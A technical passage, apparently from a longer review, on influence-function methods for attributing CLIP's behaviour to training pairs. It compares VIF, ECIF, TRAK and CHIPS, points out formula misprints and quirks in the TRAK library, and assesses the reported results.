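The formula for $\mathrm{Neg}_n$ above is the result of carrying out the expansion. The preprint of *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* prints the reciprocal of each probability instead, in the main text, in the algorithm and in the appendix:

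$$\sum_{k\neq n}\Big(\frac{1}{p_{kn}}+\frac{1}{q_{nk}}\Big).$$

The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026. A third-party summary of the ICLR version still shows the reciprocal, and the conference slides describe the expansion without giving the formula, so it is unclear whether the published version corrects the formula.

For pair 3 in the three-pair example, using the probabilities gives a negative part of 0.610, close to the exact 0.694. Using their reciprocals gives 51.9, of which 44.2 comes from pair 2, the pair that pair 3 hardly affects. The gradient of $1/p$ also points the opposite way from the gradient of $p$. A score computed from the printed formula would therefore give the most weight to the easiest negatives, with the wrong sign.

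This may be only a misprint. The experimental results stand as tests of ECIF if the experiments' code computes $p_{kn}$, but they provide little evidence about whether the derivation above works if it computes the reciprocal. The third-party summary lists the code as still to be confirmed. Anyone implementing the method should use the probability, or the exact $-\log(1-p_{kn})$, which takes no more computation because it needs only the same matrix of probabilities.

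### Exact removal and the first-order estimate

With the corrected formula, ECIF predicts that removing pair 3 lowers the total loss by $0.698+0.610=1.308$, about 6% less than the exact figure of 1.392. The pair's own terms alone would give 0.698, about half the exact figure. In this example, leaving out the pair's role as a negative causes a much larger error than approximating it.

The balance changes for harder negatives. At $p=0.6$, removal lowers the other pair's loss by 0.92, against a first-order estimate of 0.6. The gap is larger still in the gradients, which are what an influence function actually uses. Let $D_{kn}$ be the gradient of the score $S_{kn}$ minus the average gradient of image $k$'s scores with the remaining captions, weighted by the probabilities those captions would have without pair $n$. Then

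$$\nabla\big[-\log(1-p_{kn})\big]=p_{kn}\,D_{kn},\qquad \nabla p_{kn}=p_{kn}(1-p_{kn})\,D_{kn}.$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the first-order one is shorter by a factor of $1-p_{kn}$.

| Probability $p$ of the wrong answer | Exact fall in loss | First-order fall | Exact gradient weight | First-order gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
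| 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The first-order weight peaks at $p=0.5$ and then falls towards zero, so a negative with $p=0.9$ gets a smaller weight than one with $p=0.25$. This happens because the softmax is nearly saturated at $p=0.9$, where slightly downweighting the negative hardly changes the gradient but removing it altogether changes the gradient a great deal. Such negatives should be a small minority in a well-trained model. They may still be the interesting ones, for instance when two captions describe nearly the same scene and the model cannot match each to its image.

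A model with a single parameter shows that the exact version also predicts retraining better in such a case. Suppose $\theta$ is the score of a wrong caption, the right caption has score 0, and all the other data contribute $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-a)^2$ to the loss. The total is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-a)^2+\log(1+e^{\theta}).$$

Deleting the wrong caption removes the second term and moves the minimum from $\hat\theta$ to $a$, a distance of exactly $p/\lambda$. VIF predicts $p/(\lambda+p(1-p))$, and the first-order method predicts $p(1-p)/(\lambda+p(1-p))$.

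With $p=0.6$ and $\lambda=1$, the true shift is 0.60, VIF gives 0.48, and the first-order estimate is 0.19. If the other data constrain the parameter ten times as strongly ($\lambda=10$), the true shift is 0.060, VIF gives 0.059, and the first-order estimate is 0.023. VIF's relative error comes from using the old Hessian, and it nearly disappears when one example contributes little of the total curvature. The first-order estimate's relative error remains large because it depends on the wrong caption's share of one denominator, not on the size of the dataset.

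Removing several pairs from the same batch widens the gap between the first-order estimate and the exact change in loss. If three wrong captions each have probability 0.3 for an image, deleting all three lowers that image's loss by $-\log 0.1=2.30$. The first-order terms sum to 0.9, and the exact terms for three separate deletions sum to 1.07. Adding single-pair scores therefore understates the effect of removing a group of competing captions, whichever method produced them. VIF can avoid this by marking the whole group absent and computing one difference.

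### Scores for tracing a misprediction

Both methods first estimate the change in the parameters and then use it to estimate the change in some output. ECIF's basic score uses the loss on a trusted validation set as the output. If $g$ is the gradient of that loss and $\Delta_n$ is the estimated change in the parameters from removing pair $n$, the validation loss should change by about $g^\top\Delta_n$. ECIF treats the pair as harmful if this value is negative.

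This score can mislead when the aim is to explain a single error, such as one image that the model matches with the wrong caption. Some training pairs shift the parameters so much that they affect nearly every output a little, so they rank highly even for errors they have no particular connection with. ECIF therefore has a second score, relative-IS, which is the largest change in test loss that reweighting a pair's positive and negative roles can produce without moving the parameters more than a fixed distance.

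The solution has a simple geometric form. Reweighting the two roles can move the parameters in any combination of two directions,

$$a_n=H_{\mathcal L}^{-1}\nabla\mathrm{Pos}_n\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_n=H_{\mathcal L}^{-1}\nabla\mathrm{Neg}_n.$$

Among steps of a fixed length in the plane of $a_n$ and $c_n$, the test loss changes most along the projection of its gradient $g$ onto that plane. Ranking pairs by relative-IS therefore means ranking them by the length of this projection. If $a_n$ and $c_n$ are parallel, the plane reduces to a line and the score is proportional to $|g^\top a_n|/\lVert a_n\rVert$.

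As an example with one direction per pair, let $g=(1,0)$, and suppose pair A moves the parameters by $(2,10)$ and pair B by $(1,0)$. Pair A has twice the effect on the test loss, but most of its movement is along the second coordinate, which doesn't affect that loss. Its relative score is therefore $2/\sqrt{104}\approx0.20$, compared with 1 for pair B.

This is a reasonable way to find pairs with a specific connection to an error, but the score no longer estimates a leave-one-out effect. Halving a pair's influence in every direction leaves its relative score unchanged, so a pair whose removal would have almost no effect can rank first. The score also allows the pair's two roles to change in opposite directions, for example strengthening it as a positive while weakening it as a negative, which no deletion does. It measures the largest change in either direction, so it does not show whether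 the pair caused the error or helped to prevent it. Deciding which pairs to delete requires the basic score as well.

The reciprocal in the preprint would affect the relative score, although a misprinted sign or constant would not. The reciprocal changes how much each of the other pairs in the batch contributes to $c_n$, so it changes both the direction and length of $c_n$.

### What both methods assume

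VIF's derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which has a single minimum, and ECIF's error bound also relies on convexity, but CLIP's loss meets neither condition. The formulas can still be meaningful near a local minimum if the Hessian there is invertible and removing one pair does not lead training to a different minimum. If the model has not reached a minimum, its loss still has a nonzero gradient. This gradient cancels in VIF because it appears in both of the losses being subtracted, so the score does not attribute it to any one example, but retraining may still produce parameters that the formula does not predict.

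Both methods also require knowing which pairs shared a batch. ECIF keeps a record of where the chosen pairs sit in each batch, and VIF needs a loss that is a fixed function of the list $b$. Real training reshuffles the data, so a score computed with one set of batches may depend on which pairs happened to be batched together. Averaging scores over several random sets of batches reduces this problem, but it takes more computation and leaves other sources of variation, such as the starting parameters. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs changes with the data. This suits CLIP well, since its leave-one-out effect is already an average over runs.

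Deep networks usually have directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the Hessian $H$ has no inverse. ECIF adds a penalty $\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which adds $\delta$ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the curvature in flat directions positive, but the ranking may depend on $\delta$, and a small $\delta$ leaves strongly negative curvature negative. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues) avoids the inverse by sampling parameters near the trained model and estimating statistics of the loss there. The paper reports that this scales to networks with billions of parameters. In principle, one could combine this method with VIF's difference in losses, since the two replace different parts of the classical formula.

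An influence function derived for the right loss can still give inaccurate scores, because its linear estimate can be poor even when the Hessian is invertible. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that a rescaled version predicted the effect of removing examples significantly better than standard influence functions on a range of real datasets. They also constructed a simple kind of data poisoning that the rescaled version detects and standard influence functions miss.

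### Making the scores computable

Neither method can store the full Hessian of a large encoder. Deng, Tang and Ma tried two ways of approximating the inverse Hessian on a Cox model that contained a small neural network. With 41,000 parameters, the explicit Hessian no longer fitted in memory. Conjugate gradient, which solves $H_{\mathcal L}x=g$ using only products of the Hessian with vectors, took 113 seconds. LiSSA, which estimates the solution from randomly sampled terms of the loss, took 68 seconds. LiSSA can handle a loss that isn't decomposable as long as it is a sum of simpler terms, and CLIP's loss is a sum over batches.

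ECIF uses a low-rank gradient projection called LoGra to shrink the Hessian before inverting it. In a linear layer, the gradient of the weights is a sum of products $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is an input to the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matching output. LoGra multiplies $x$ and $\delta$ each by a small matrix before forming the product, so it never has to store the full gradient. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, reducing each side to 32 numbers cuts the gradient from about a million entries to 1,024. The layer's block of the Hessian shrinks from about $10^{12}$ entries to about a million, which is small enough to invert directly. However, the score doesn't reflect any difference between pairs that lies outside the retained directions.

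Coupling adds computation that neither trick removes. The gradient of a pair's negative part depends on every image and caption in the batch, so computing it separately for each of 32,768 pairs would mean backpropagating the whole batch through the encoders 32,768 times. For a single output $f$, one can avoid this by computing $v=H_{\mathcal L}^{-1}\nabla f$ once, then using forward-mode differentiation to find how fast every score $S_{ij}$ changes as the parameters move along $v$. One such pass gives the rates for the whole batch, and combining them using the matrix of probabilities gives an influence score for each pair. Each output needs its own pass, so the computation grows with the number of outputs to explain.

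## Choosing which output of CLIP to attribute

VIF and ECIF estimate how removing a training pair would shift CLIP's parameters. Turning that shift into an attribution score requires a model output function $f$ that returns a single number. If $f$ returned several, each would have its own gradient and could rank the training pairs differently. For a classifier, the log-odds of the correct class is a natural choice. CLIP returns two embeddings, each a list of hundreds of numbers, and there are several reasonable ways to reduce them to a single number.

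### Four outputs and the questions they answer

Let $u$ be the embedding of an image and $v$ the embedding of a caption. Within some batch, let $p$ be the probability of matching the image to the caption, and $q$ the probability of matching the caption to the image. For zero-shot classification, let $v_1,\dots,v_K$ be the embeddings of the class captions.

| Output | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
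| Cosine similarity | $u^\top v$ | Which training pairs brought this image and caption closer together? |
| Loss in a given batch | $-\log p-\log q$ | Which pairs helped or hurt the matching of the two in this batch? |
| Log-odds of the right match | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ | Which pairs put the right match ahead of these alternatives? |
| Zero-shot class margin | $\frac{u^\top v_c}{\tau}-\log\sum_{k\neq c}e^{u^\top v_k/\tau}$ | Which pairs made the model prefer class $c$ to the other classes? |

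These questions can have different answers. Suppose a photograph of a woman has similarity 0.28 with "a photo of a nurse" and 0.27 with "a photo of a doctor". At $\tau=0.01$, the model assigns "nurse" a probability of 73%. If removing one group of training pairs lowered both similarities by 0.03, the classification would not change. If removing a second group lowered the "nurse" similarity by 0.01 and raised the "doctor" similarity by 0.01, the probability of "nurse" would drop to 27%. Attributing the "nurse" similarity would give the first group a score three times as high as the second, although only the second group affects the label.

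Similarity is the only one of the four outputs that can be computed without other images or captions to compare against, but its scale can differ between trained models. When Park and colleagues retrained CLIP to test TRAK, they divided each similarity by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarities in the dataset. They had computed the TRAK scores for the log-odds, so they tested the scores against a different output from the one the scores were built to predict.

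The batch loss and the log-odds are closely related. Write $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the log-odds of the image's match. Then

$$\nabla \log p=(1-p)\,\nabla m,\qquad \nabla p=p(1-p)\,\nabla m.$$

All three gradients point in the same direction, so for one image and a fixed set of captions, an influence function ranks the training pairs identically whether $f$ is the probability, its logarithm or the log-odds. The choice matters when $f$ adds up several terms. A test image matched with $p=0.99$ has a log-probability gradient only a hundredth as long as its log-odds gradient, so attributing the average loss over a test set mostly explains the poorly matched examples. The sum $p+q$, which Ki and Chung use, gives little weight both to well-matched examples and to those the model gets badly wrong.

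### How TRAK computes its scores

TRAK treats a trained network as a logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good leave-one-out approximation. Consider a classifier that gives the right class probability $p$. With the log-odds as its output, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the training loss is

$$-\log p=\log\left(1+e^{-f}\right),$$

which is the loss of a logistic regression with score $f$. The network is still not a logistic regression, because $f$ is not linear in the parameters. TRAK therefore replaces $f$ with its tangent at the trained parameters:

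$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\hat\theta)+\nabla f(z;\hat\theta)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(z;\hat\theta)$ now plays the part of the input features of example $z$.

This gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK shortens it by multiplying it by a matrix $P$ of random numbers. The result, $\phi(z)=P^\top\nabla f(z;\hat\theta)$, is a list of $k$ numbers. Random projections approximately preserve inner products between gradients, and the formula that follows depends mainly on these inner products. For CLIP, Park and colleagues used $k=20{,}000$.

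The third step estimates the leave-one-out effect by taking one Newton step from the trained parameters on the data without the example. Park and colleagues found that they could drop two terms from the resulting formula, which leaves

$$\mathrm{score}(z_i)=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i),$$

where $z$ is the test example, $z_i$ is a training example, and the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all the training examples. A positive score means that $z_i$ raised the output, so removing it should lower $f$.

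The matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ replaces the inverse Hessian. Suppose 100 training examples have features $(1,0)$, one has features $(0,1)$, and the test example has $(1,1)$. Plain dot products would give every training example a score of 1. Here $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so before multiplying by $1-p_i$, each of the 100 duplicates scores 0.01 and the single example still scores 1. The duplicates' low scores match their small leave-one-out effects. $\Phi^\top\Phi$ also never has negative curvature, unlike the true Hessian of a deep network.

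The factor $1-p_i$, the *loss weight*, is the same probability of a wrong answer that appears in Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression.

Park and colleagues measured how much each part of the formula above contributes on the task of telling cats from dogs. They trained models on random halves of the data and computed the rank correlation between the models' actual outputs and the outputs predicted by adding up scores. The full formula reached a correlation of 0.499. Without the loss weight it reached 0.391, and without $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ only 0.056. The last variant is close to TracIn, which also compares gradients without correcting for the other examples.

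The fourth step averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to even out random differences between runs. TRAK averages the loss weights and the rest of the formula separately and then multiplies the two averages, which did better than averaging finished scores (0.499 against 0.416). On the cats-and-dogs task, the correlation rose from 0.096 with one model to about 0.5 with 100. Park and colleagues used 100 models for CLIP too, which was possible because they trained on MS COCO, a small set of captioned photographs. Nobody is likely to train 100 copies of a web-scale CLIP. Saved checkpoints may be a workable substitute that takes less compute, since on CIFAR-10 a hundred checkpoints from ten runs did almost as well as a hundred separate runs (0.350 against 0.355).

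An optional last step sets small scores to zero. It helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks.

### TRAK's output function for CLIP

Park and colleagues treat CLIP's two matching directions as two classification problems and add up their log-odds:

$$f=\log\frac{p_{ii}}{1-p_{ii}}+\log\frac{q_{ii}}{1-q_{ii}}.$$

They then write this out in terms of similarities as

$$-\log\sum_{1\le j\le n}e^{S_{ij}-S_{ii}}-\log\sum_{1\le j\le n}e^{S_{ji}-S_{ii}}.$$

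The two expressions are not equal. The sums run over all $j$, so the first term equals $\log p_{ii}$ and the second equals $\log q_{ii}$. The log-odds require sums over $j\neq i$ only. Both the preprint and the ICML 2023 version have the sum over all $j$.

For TRAK, the difference is more than a rescaling. With the sum over all $j$, $f$ is the pair's loss with the sign reversed, and Park and colleagues themselves warn that using the loss as the output "does not work well". Linearising $f$ would make the training loss, $-f$, linear in the parameters, so it would have no minimum for the logistic-regression formula to approximate. The gradient features would also contain a factor of about $1-p_i$, and the loss weight would then apply that factor a second time. If two training pairs were identical except that one was matched with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.5, the first should count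 a fifth as much as the second, but with the printed formula it would count a twenty-fifth as much.

Even the correct log-odds fit CLIP only approximately, because the loss depends on each of the two log-odds, not just their sum. If both are 0, the loss is 1.39. If one is 4 and the other $-4$, the sum is still 0 but the loss is 4.04. A single loss weight gives the right gradient only when $p_{ii}=q_{ii}$. The approximation probably does little harm for pairs that are about equally easy to match in both directions. It is less accurate for a distinctive photograph with a generic caption such as "image 1", where the photograph may be easy to tell apart from others and the caption impossible.

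### What the TRAK library computes

Park and colleagues released a software library with the paper. Users of the library define two functions, which TRAK's documentation describes as the output itself and the derivative of the training loss with respect to that output. For CLIP, the library already includes both, but its code differs from the paper in ways that affect the scores.

The output of a pair depends on the other captions and images in its batch, but the library computes gradients for one pair at a time. The CLIP output function in TRAK's code solves this with a simulated batch. The user first runs the model over part of the data, and the library stores the resulting embeddings, up to 50,000 by default. For each pair, it then draws 300 stored captions and 300 stored images as the alternatives and computes

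$$-\log\sum_{j}e^{u^\top v_j-u^\top v}-\log\sum_{j}e^{u_j^\top v-u^\top v}$$

over those stand-ins. Since the draw usually does not contain the pair itself, this is the log-odds form, without the error in the paper's formula. (The TRAK tutorial prints yet another formula, which takes the logarithm of a negative number whenever the right match beats all the alternatives.) Each pair gets a draw of its own, because the gradient code in TRAK requests different random numbers for every example it processes.

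The library stores the embeddings without gradients, so the stand-ins are constants. In real training, the loss of a pair pushes its image away from the wrong captions and those captions away from the image. The simulated batch keeps only the first effect. It also leaves out every term in which the pair is a wrong answer for another pair. Those terms made up half of pair 3's effect in the earlier example.

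Suppose a training photograph of a woman operating on a patient is captioned "a surgeon", and the same batch contains a photograph of a woman captioned "a nurse". The surgeon pair's caption is wrong for the nurse photograph, so training moves that photograph away from "a surgeon". This may strengthen the link between women and nursing. TRAK computes the surgeon pair's score only from the match between its own photograph and caption. The score still reflects some of the pair's effect on other pairs, because all pairs share the encoders' parameters, but it omits this direct repulsion.

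*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) learns a weight for each training pair by differentiating through the training process. The paper gives a simplified formula for a weighted CLIP loss but describes it as incorrect because it leaves out the cross terms between pairs. Its appendix uses a loss that includes them.

Three details of the library's code deserve attention from anyone who uses it on CLIP.

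To compute the output, the code compares raw cosine similarities, which lie between $-1$ and 1, without applying a temperature. A trained CLIP model first multiplies them by as much as 100. The constructor accepts a temperature, but the code uses it only for the loss weight, where it multiplies the similarities, so a user who wants $\tau=0.01$ has to enter 100.

When drawing stand-ins, the code weights each stored embedding by its position $0,1,2,\dots$, so it never draws the first one and draws the last ones most often. In the tutorial's setting, where each draw takes 300 of the 600 stored embeddings, the last embedding appears in about 80% of draws. This hardly matters for shuffled data, but with data sorted by source it over-represents the sources at the end. If the dataset is smaller than the requested number of embeddings, the code also leaves the remaining rows as zeros and draws from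 them too, and these rows get the largest weights because they come last. With 10,000 pairs and the default of 50,000 rows, about 96% of the stand-ins would be zeros.

The code computes the loss weight $1-p$ from the pairs the user passes in together, not from the simulated batch. The tutorial passes in one pair at a time, and in a batch of one the right match always has probability 1, so the weight is exactly zero. TRAK multiplies every score by this weight at the end, so all the scores are zero. Park and colleagues' COCO scores identified pairs whose removal clearly weakened the target match, so their experiment cannot have run this way.

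Passing in larger groups of pairs avoids the zeros. It probably also requires a small change to the code, because the code returns the CLIP weights as a flat list and the library keeps them in a column. When averaging over several models, the user should recompute the stored embeddings for each one. Separately trained CLIP models do not share a coordinate system, so one model's caption embeddings are meaningless as alternatives in another's space.

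### How the choice of alternatives changes the scores

The missing temperature largely determines how much the stand-ins matter. Suppose an image has similarity 0.30 with its own caption, 0.28 with one confusing caption in the dataset, and 0.10 with ordinary captions. The table shows the image's log-odds against 300 alternatives, with and without the confusing caption among them.

| | Log-odds without the confusing caption | Log-odds with it | Its share of the total weight of the alternatives |
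|---|---|---|---|
| With $\tau=0.01$ | 14.3 | 2.0 | over 99.99% |
| Without temperature | $-5.5038$ | $-5.5044$ | 0.4% |

With the model's own temperature, one caption almost entirely determines the output and its gradient, so the attribution explains why the image lies closer to its own caption than to that one. If the draw misses the confusing caption, the comparison is instead with the most similar of 300 mostly unrelated captions. A draw of 300 from 50,000 includes any particular caption only about 0.6% of the time, so redrawing the stand-ins could considerably change the ranking of the training pairs.

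Without temperature, all 300 captions count almost equally, so the output is very nearly the similarity of image and caption, minus the average similarity to random captions, plus a constant. Redrawing the random captions should change the scores only slightly, because the average of 300 random embeddings is already close to the average of all of them. The library's output is stable because it gives hard negatives almost no extra weight. It therefore measures cosine similarity, corrected for captions that are similar to everything, more than whether the correct pair scores higher than its competitors.

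The loss weight, by contrast, uses the temperature and depends on which pairs the user processes together. In a group of 32 with only ordinary captions, the image above has $1-p\approx 6\times10^{-8}$. If the confusing caption is in the group, $1-p$ is 0.12, about two million times as large. The final score scales with this weight (averaged over the two directions), so a training pair can move far up or down the ranking because of its neighbours in the data file. Averaging over models does not help if every model processes the pairs in the same order. The library accepts explicit positions for the pairs, so a user can regroup them for each model. Larger groups also give steadier weights.

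A better simulated batch need not take much more compute. Stored embeddings need no gradients, so comparing a pair with 30,000 of them instead of 300 adds little more than a larger matrix product. One could then use the model's real temperature and include the same alternatives for every pair. A set of 300 embeddings is half the size of a training batch for the COCO models, which used batches of 600, but less than one per cent of a batch for OpenAI's CLIP, which used batches of 32,768.

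### An output for models without captions

Some image models learn without captions or labels, by giving similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same picture. Harilal, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *Where Did Your Model Learn That?*, built an output for these models that avoids alternatives altogether. It is the cosine distance $d$ between the embedding of an image and the embedding of the same image with random noise added. Their score for the image is

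$$-\nabla d^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla d.$$

The same gradient appears on both sides, so this is a *self-influence*. It estimates how much training on an image affects the model's handling of that image. Harilal and colleagues leave the influence of one image on another to future work.

Harilal and colleagues tested three training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: SimCLR, which is contrastive like CLIP, and BYOL and Barlow Twins, which do not use negatives. Scores from independent training runs correlated above 0.96. Duplicates tended to get low scores, and with BYOL the five lowest-scoring car images all showed the same car. The highest-scoring images in CIFAR-100 mostly had plain white or black backgrounds. Removing the highest-scoring images and retraining improved classification accuracy for all three methods but made a supervised classifier worse. Harilal and colleagues suggest that images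 with plain backgrounds draw unrelated objects together. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the background separately from other features of these images.

It is less clear that the score measures influence. In the simplified linear model that Harilal and colleagues analyse, it equals $-2$ times the squared distance that the noise moves the embedding. Ranking images by influence would then be the same as ranking them by sensitivity to noise, which requires no gradients or Hessian and does not depend on the other training images. Deep networks may behave differently, but one would also expect the stability across runs from a measure of sensitivity. For SimCLR, the score also leaves out the image's role as a negative, since $d$ involves only the image itself.

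The same caution applies to their fairness result. They trained BYOL on FairFace, a race-balanced set of face photographs, and found Black and Middle Eastern faces over-represented among the 100 highest-scoring images. Many high-scoring images were also badly lit or showed faces turned to the side. The result could mean that the model represents some groups' faces less consistently, but it does not identify which training images caused this.

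This output would test only the image encoder if applied to CLIP unchanged, because it doesn't use the caption. The closest equivalent would replace the noisy copy with the caption, which turns $d$ into one minus the pair's cosine similarity. *Captured by Captions* (2025) studies a related quantity. It defines memorisation in CLIP as a pair's alignment score in a model trained on the pair minus its score in a model trained without it. The subtraction matters because a pair with a simple image and an obvious caption can score highly in both models, which means it is well aligned but not memorised.

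### Fitting the output to the question

The zero-shot margin is the best choice for a question about a label or an association, such as why a model calls a woman a nurse and not a doctor. The user names the alternatives, so none need to be sampled, and gradients can flow through all the captions. Measures of association bias average similar comparisons over many images and can be attributed in the same way.

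For a retrieval error, where the model matches an image with the wrong caption, the log-odds work if the wrong caption is among the alternatives. A random simulated batch will almost always leave it out. Cosine similarity is the right output when people use the similarity itself, for instance when they keep only image-text pairs above a fixed CLIP score. The loss on a trusted validation set is suitable for finding which training pairs help or harm the model overall.

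TRAK can accommodate all of these, because the test example and the training pairs can use different outputs. The training side needs the matching log-odds so that the loss resembles a logistic regression loss. TRAK can then apply the estimated shift in parameters to any differentiable output. The library calls the same function in both stages, so a user who wants a zero-shot margin has to switch functions before scoring the test examples.

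If an influence estimate omits a training pair's role as a negative, no choice of output can make up for it, because that role enters through the pair's gradient. VIF's difference in batch losses includes this role, and one could combine that difference with a zero-shot margin. The surgeon pair's influence score would then include the effect of pushing the nurse photograph away from the surgeon caption.

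## Cheaper scores for web-scale data

VIF, ECIF and TRAK all need a gradient for every training pair and some substitute for the inverse Hessian. That is manageable for a small dataset such as MS COCO, but web datasets are far larger. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives 400 million pairs for the public dataset LAION-400M and 5.85 billion for its successor, LAION-5B. Two newer methods, CHIPS and InfCLIP, score pairs with much less computation. CHIPS computes gradients for only a small part of the model, and InfCLIP computes none. Both methods are designed for selecting training data, so most of the evidence is about how well a model performs after training on the selected pairs.

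### The cost of full gradients

A model with 100 million parameters is small for CLIP, but its gradient for one pair has 100 million entries and takes up 200 megabytes at two bytes each. Storing the gradients for 400 million pairs would take 80 petabytes, and LAION-5B would need more than an exabyte. The Hessian would have $10^{16}$ entries, and inverting it directly would take around $10^{24}$ operations.

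| Stored for each pair | Numbers per pair | Total for 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of all 100 million parameters | 100,000,000 | 80 petabytes |
| Gradient of projection heads and temperature | 655,361 | 520 terabytes |
| The same gradient, compressed | 4,096 | 3.3 terabytes |
| Image and caption embeddings | 1,024 | 0.8 terabytes |

The second and third rows use the sizes in CHIPS's main experiments, and the last row shows what InfCLIP requires. A method with one fixed target can avoid this storage by discarding each gradient after scoring the pair. But every new target requires roughly another training pass over the whole dataset, and TracIn requires one such pass per checkpoint. The same problem arises with language models. *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, which introduced the LoGra projection that ECIF uses, identifies compute and memory as the main limits on data valuation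 at that scale.

### How CHIPS scores a pair

CHIPS (Zhuang et al., CVPR 2026) selects image-text pairs for adapting a general CLIP model to a specialist field such as medicine. The user supplies a large pool of pairs and a small target set from the tasks the model should improve on. The main experiments used 200 target samples per task.

The method computes gradients only for the two projection heads and the temperature. Let $g(z)$ be this gradient for pair $z$'s own loss, and $g_T$ the average gradient over the target set. The core of the score is

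$$A(z) = g(z)^\top M^{-1} g_T,$$

where $M$ stands in for the Hessian. A large positive value means that a training step on $z$ should lower the target loss. CHIPS computes the product $M^{-1}g_T$ only once, as Koh and Liang do in their method.

To build $M$, CHIPS averages products of gradients, first of each pair with itself and then of each pair with the others:

$$C_{\text{self}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top, \qquad C_{\text{cross}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} g_i g_j^\top,$$

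$$M = (1-\alpha)\,C_{\text{self}} + \alpha\, C_{\text{cross}} + \lambda I.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the mix, and $\lambda$ keeps $M$ safely invertible. Zhuang and colleagues include $C_{\text{cross}}$ to capture the coupling between pairs that CLIP's loss creates. It can capture very little of that coupling, however. Writing $\bar g$ for the average gradient and multiplying out the sum gives

$$C_{\text{cross}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\,\bar g\,\bar g^\top - \frac{1}{N-1}\,C_{\text{self}}.$$

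For large $N$ this is almost exactly $\bar g\,\bar g^\top$, which depends only on the average gradient and not on which pairs are hard negatives for each other. It mainly subtracts from each pair's score a multiple of the pair's agreement with the average gradient. This may still help selection by favouring pairs whose gradients differ from the average.

CHIPS then compresses each gradient with a random projection called CountSketch, which assigns each entry to one of 4,096 slots, gives it a random sign and sums the entries in each slot. This shrinks $M$ from about $4\times10^{11}$ entries to 17 million.

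Finally, CHIPS multiplies $A(z)$ by two weights. The *learnability* weight is small for pairs the model already matches confidently and large for pairs with a close competitor in the batch. The *relevance* weight compares the pair's image and caption with the average image and caption of the target set, and always lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

These weights make the score less like an influence estimate. The gradient of a pair's loss already shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so the learnability weight discounts confident pairs a second time. The relevance weight favours pairs that resemble the target, although influential examples need not resemble the outputs they affect. CHIPS also leaves out a pair's role as a negative for other pairs, because it uses only the gradient of the pair's own loss.

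### How closely the small gradient tracks the full one

The evidence for using so few parameters is a single measurement, a rank correlation of 0.83 with full-model scores on 100,000 medical pairs. Zhuang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the ordinary correlation between the two kinds of score. The bound depends on how well the gradient for these few parameters predicts the rest of the gradient, and it is uninformative if the prediction is poor in some directions.

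A correlation of 0.83 is high enough for selecting a large share of a dataset, but less reassuring for finding the few pairs behind one behaviour. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the top 100 of the 100,000 pairs on one list would include only about a third of the top 100 on the other. The full-model score is also an approximation, so the correlation does not show how well either score predicts the results of retraining.

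### CHIPS on medical data

In the main experiment, Zhuang and colleagues started from MetaCLIP, an openly released CLIP-style model, and trained it further on parts of BIOMEDICA, a pool of 24 million biomedical image-text pairs. They tested it on 17 medical and 31 general benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. For retrieval, accuracy is how often the first search result is correct.

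| Pairs used for further training | Medical | General classification | General retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.51 | 53.15 | 29.23 |
| 10%, random | 24.78 | 52.21 | 29.28 |
| 10%, TracIn | 26.46 | 47.26 | 26.36 |
| 10%, CHIPS | 27.03 | 47.88 | 25.71 |
| 30%, random | 26.28 | 50.98 | 29.85 |
| 30%, TracIn | 25.68 | 46.23 | 25.15 |
| 30%, CHIPS | 29.96 | 46.34 | 26.11 |
| All | 31.51 | 49.72 | 24.20 |

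CHIPS had the best medical average of all the selection methods at 10%, 20% and 30% of the data. At 10%, it also beat training on a random half of the pool, which scored 26.26. The abstract states that 30% of the data "matches" the full dataset, but the model trained on the full dataset scored 1.55 points higher. That model also trained for more than three times as many steps, because every run made five passes over its data.

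The abstract's other claim, that CHIPS loses the least general ability, does not fit these results. Random selection kept more general ability at every size, and training on the whole pool kept more on classification. Among the gradient-based methods, TRAK and a plain gradient product did slightly better than CHIPS on general classification at 10% and 20%. For classification, the claim holds only against TracIn.

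It is hard to tell how much of the medical gain comes from better influence estimates. With 10% of the data, the curvature-corrected score without the two weights reached 25.98, compared with 26.46 for TracIn, although it did better than TracIn at 20% and 30%. Zhuang and colleagues computed the TracIn and TRAK baselines on the same small set of parameters as CHIPS. Their TRAK baseline also leaves out the loss weight, which made a considerable difference in Park and colleagues' tests. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the original methods would perform.

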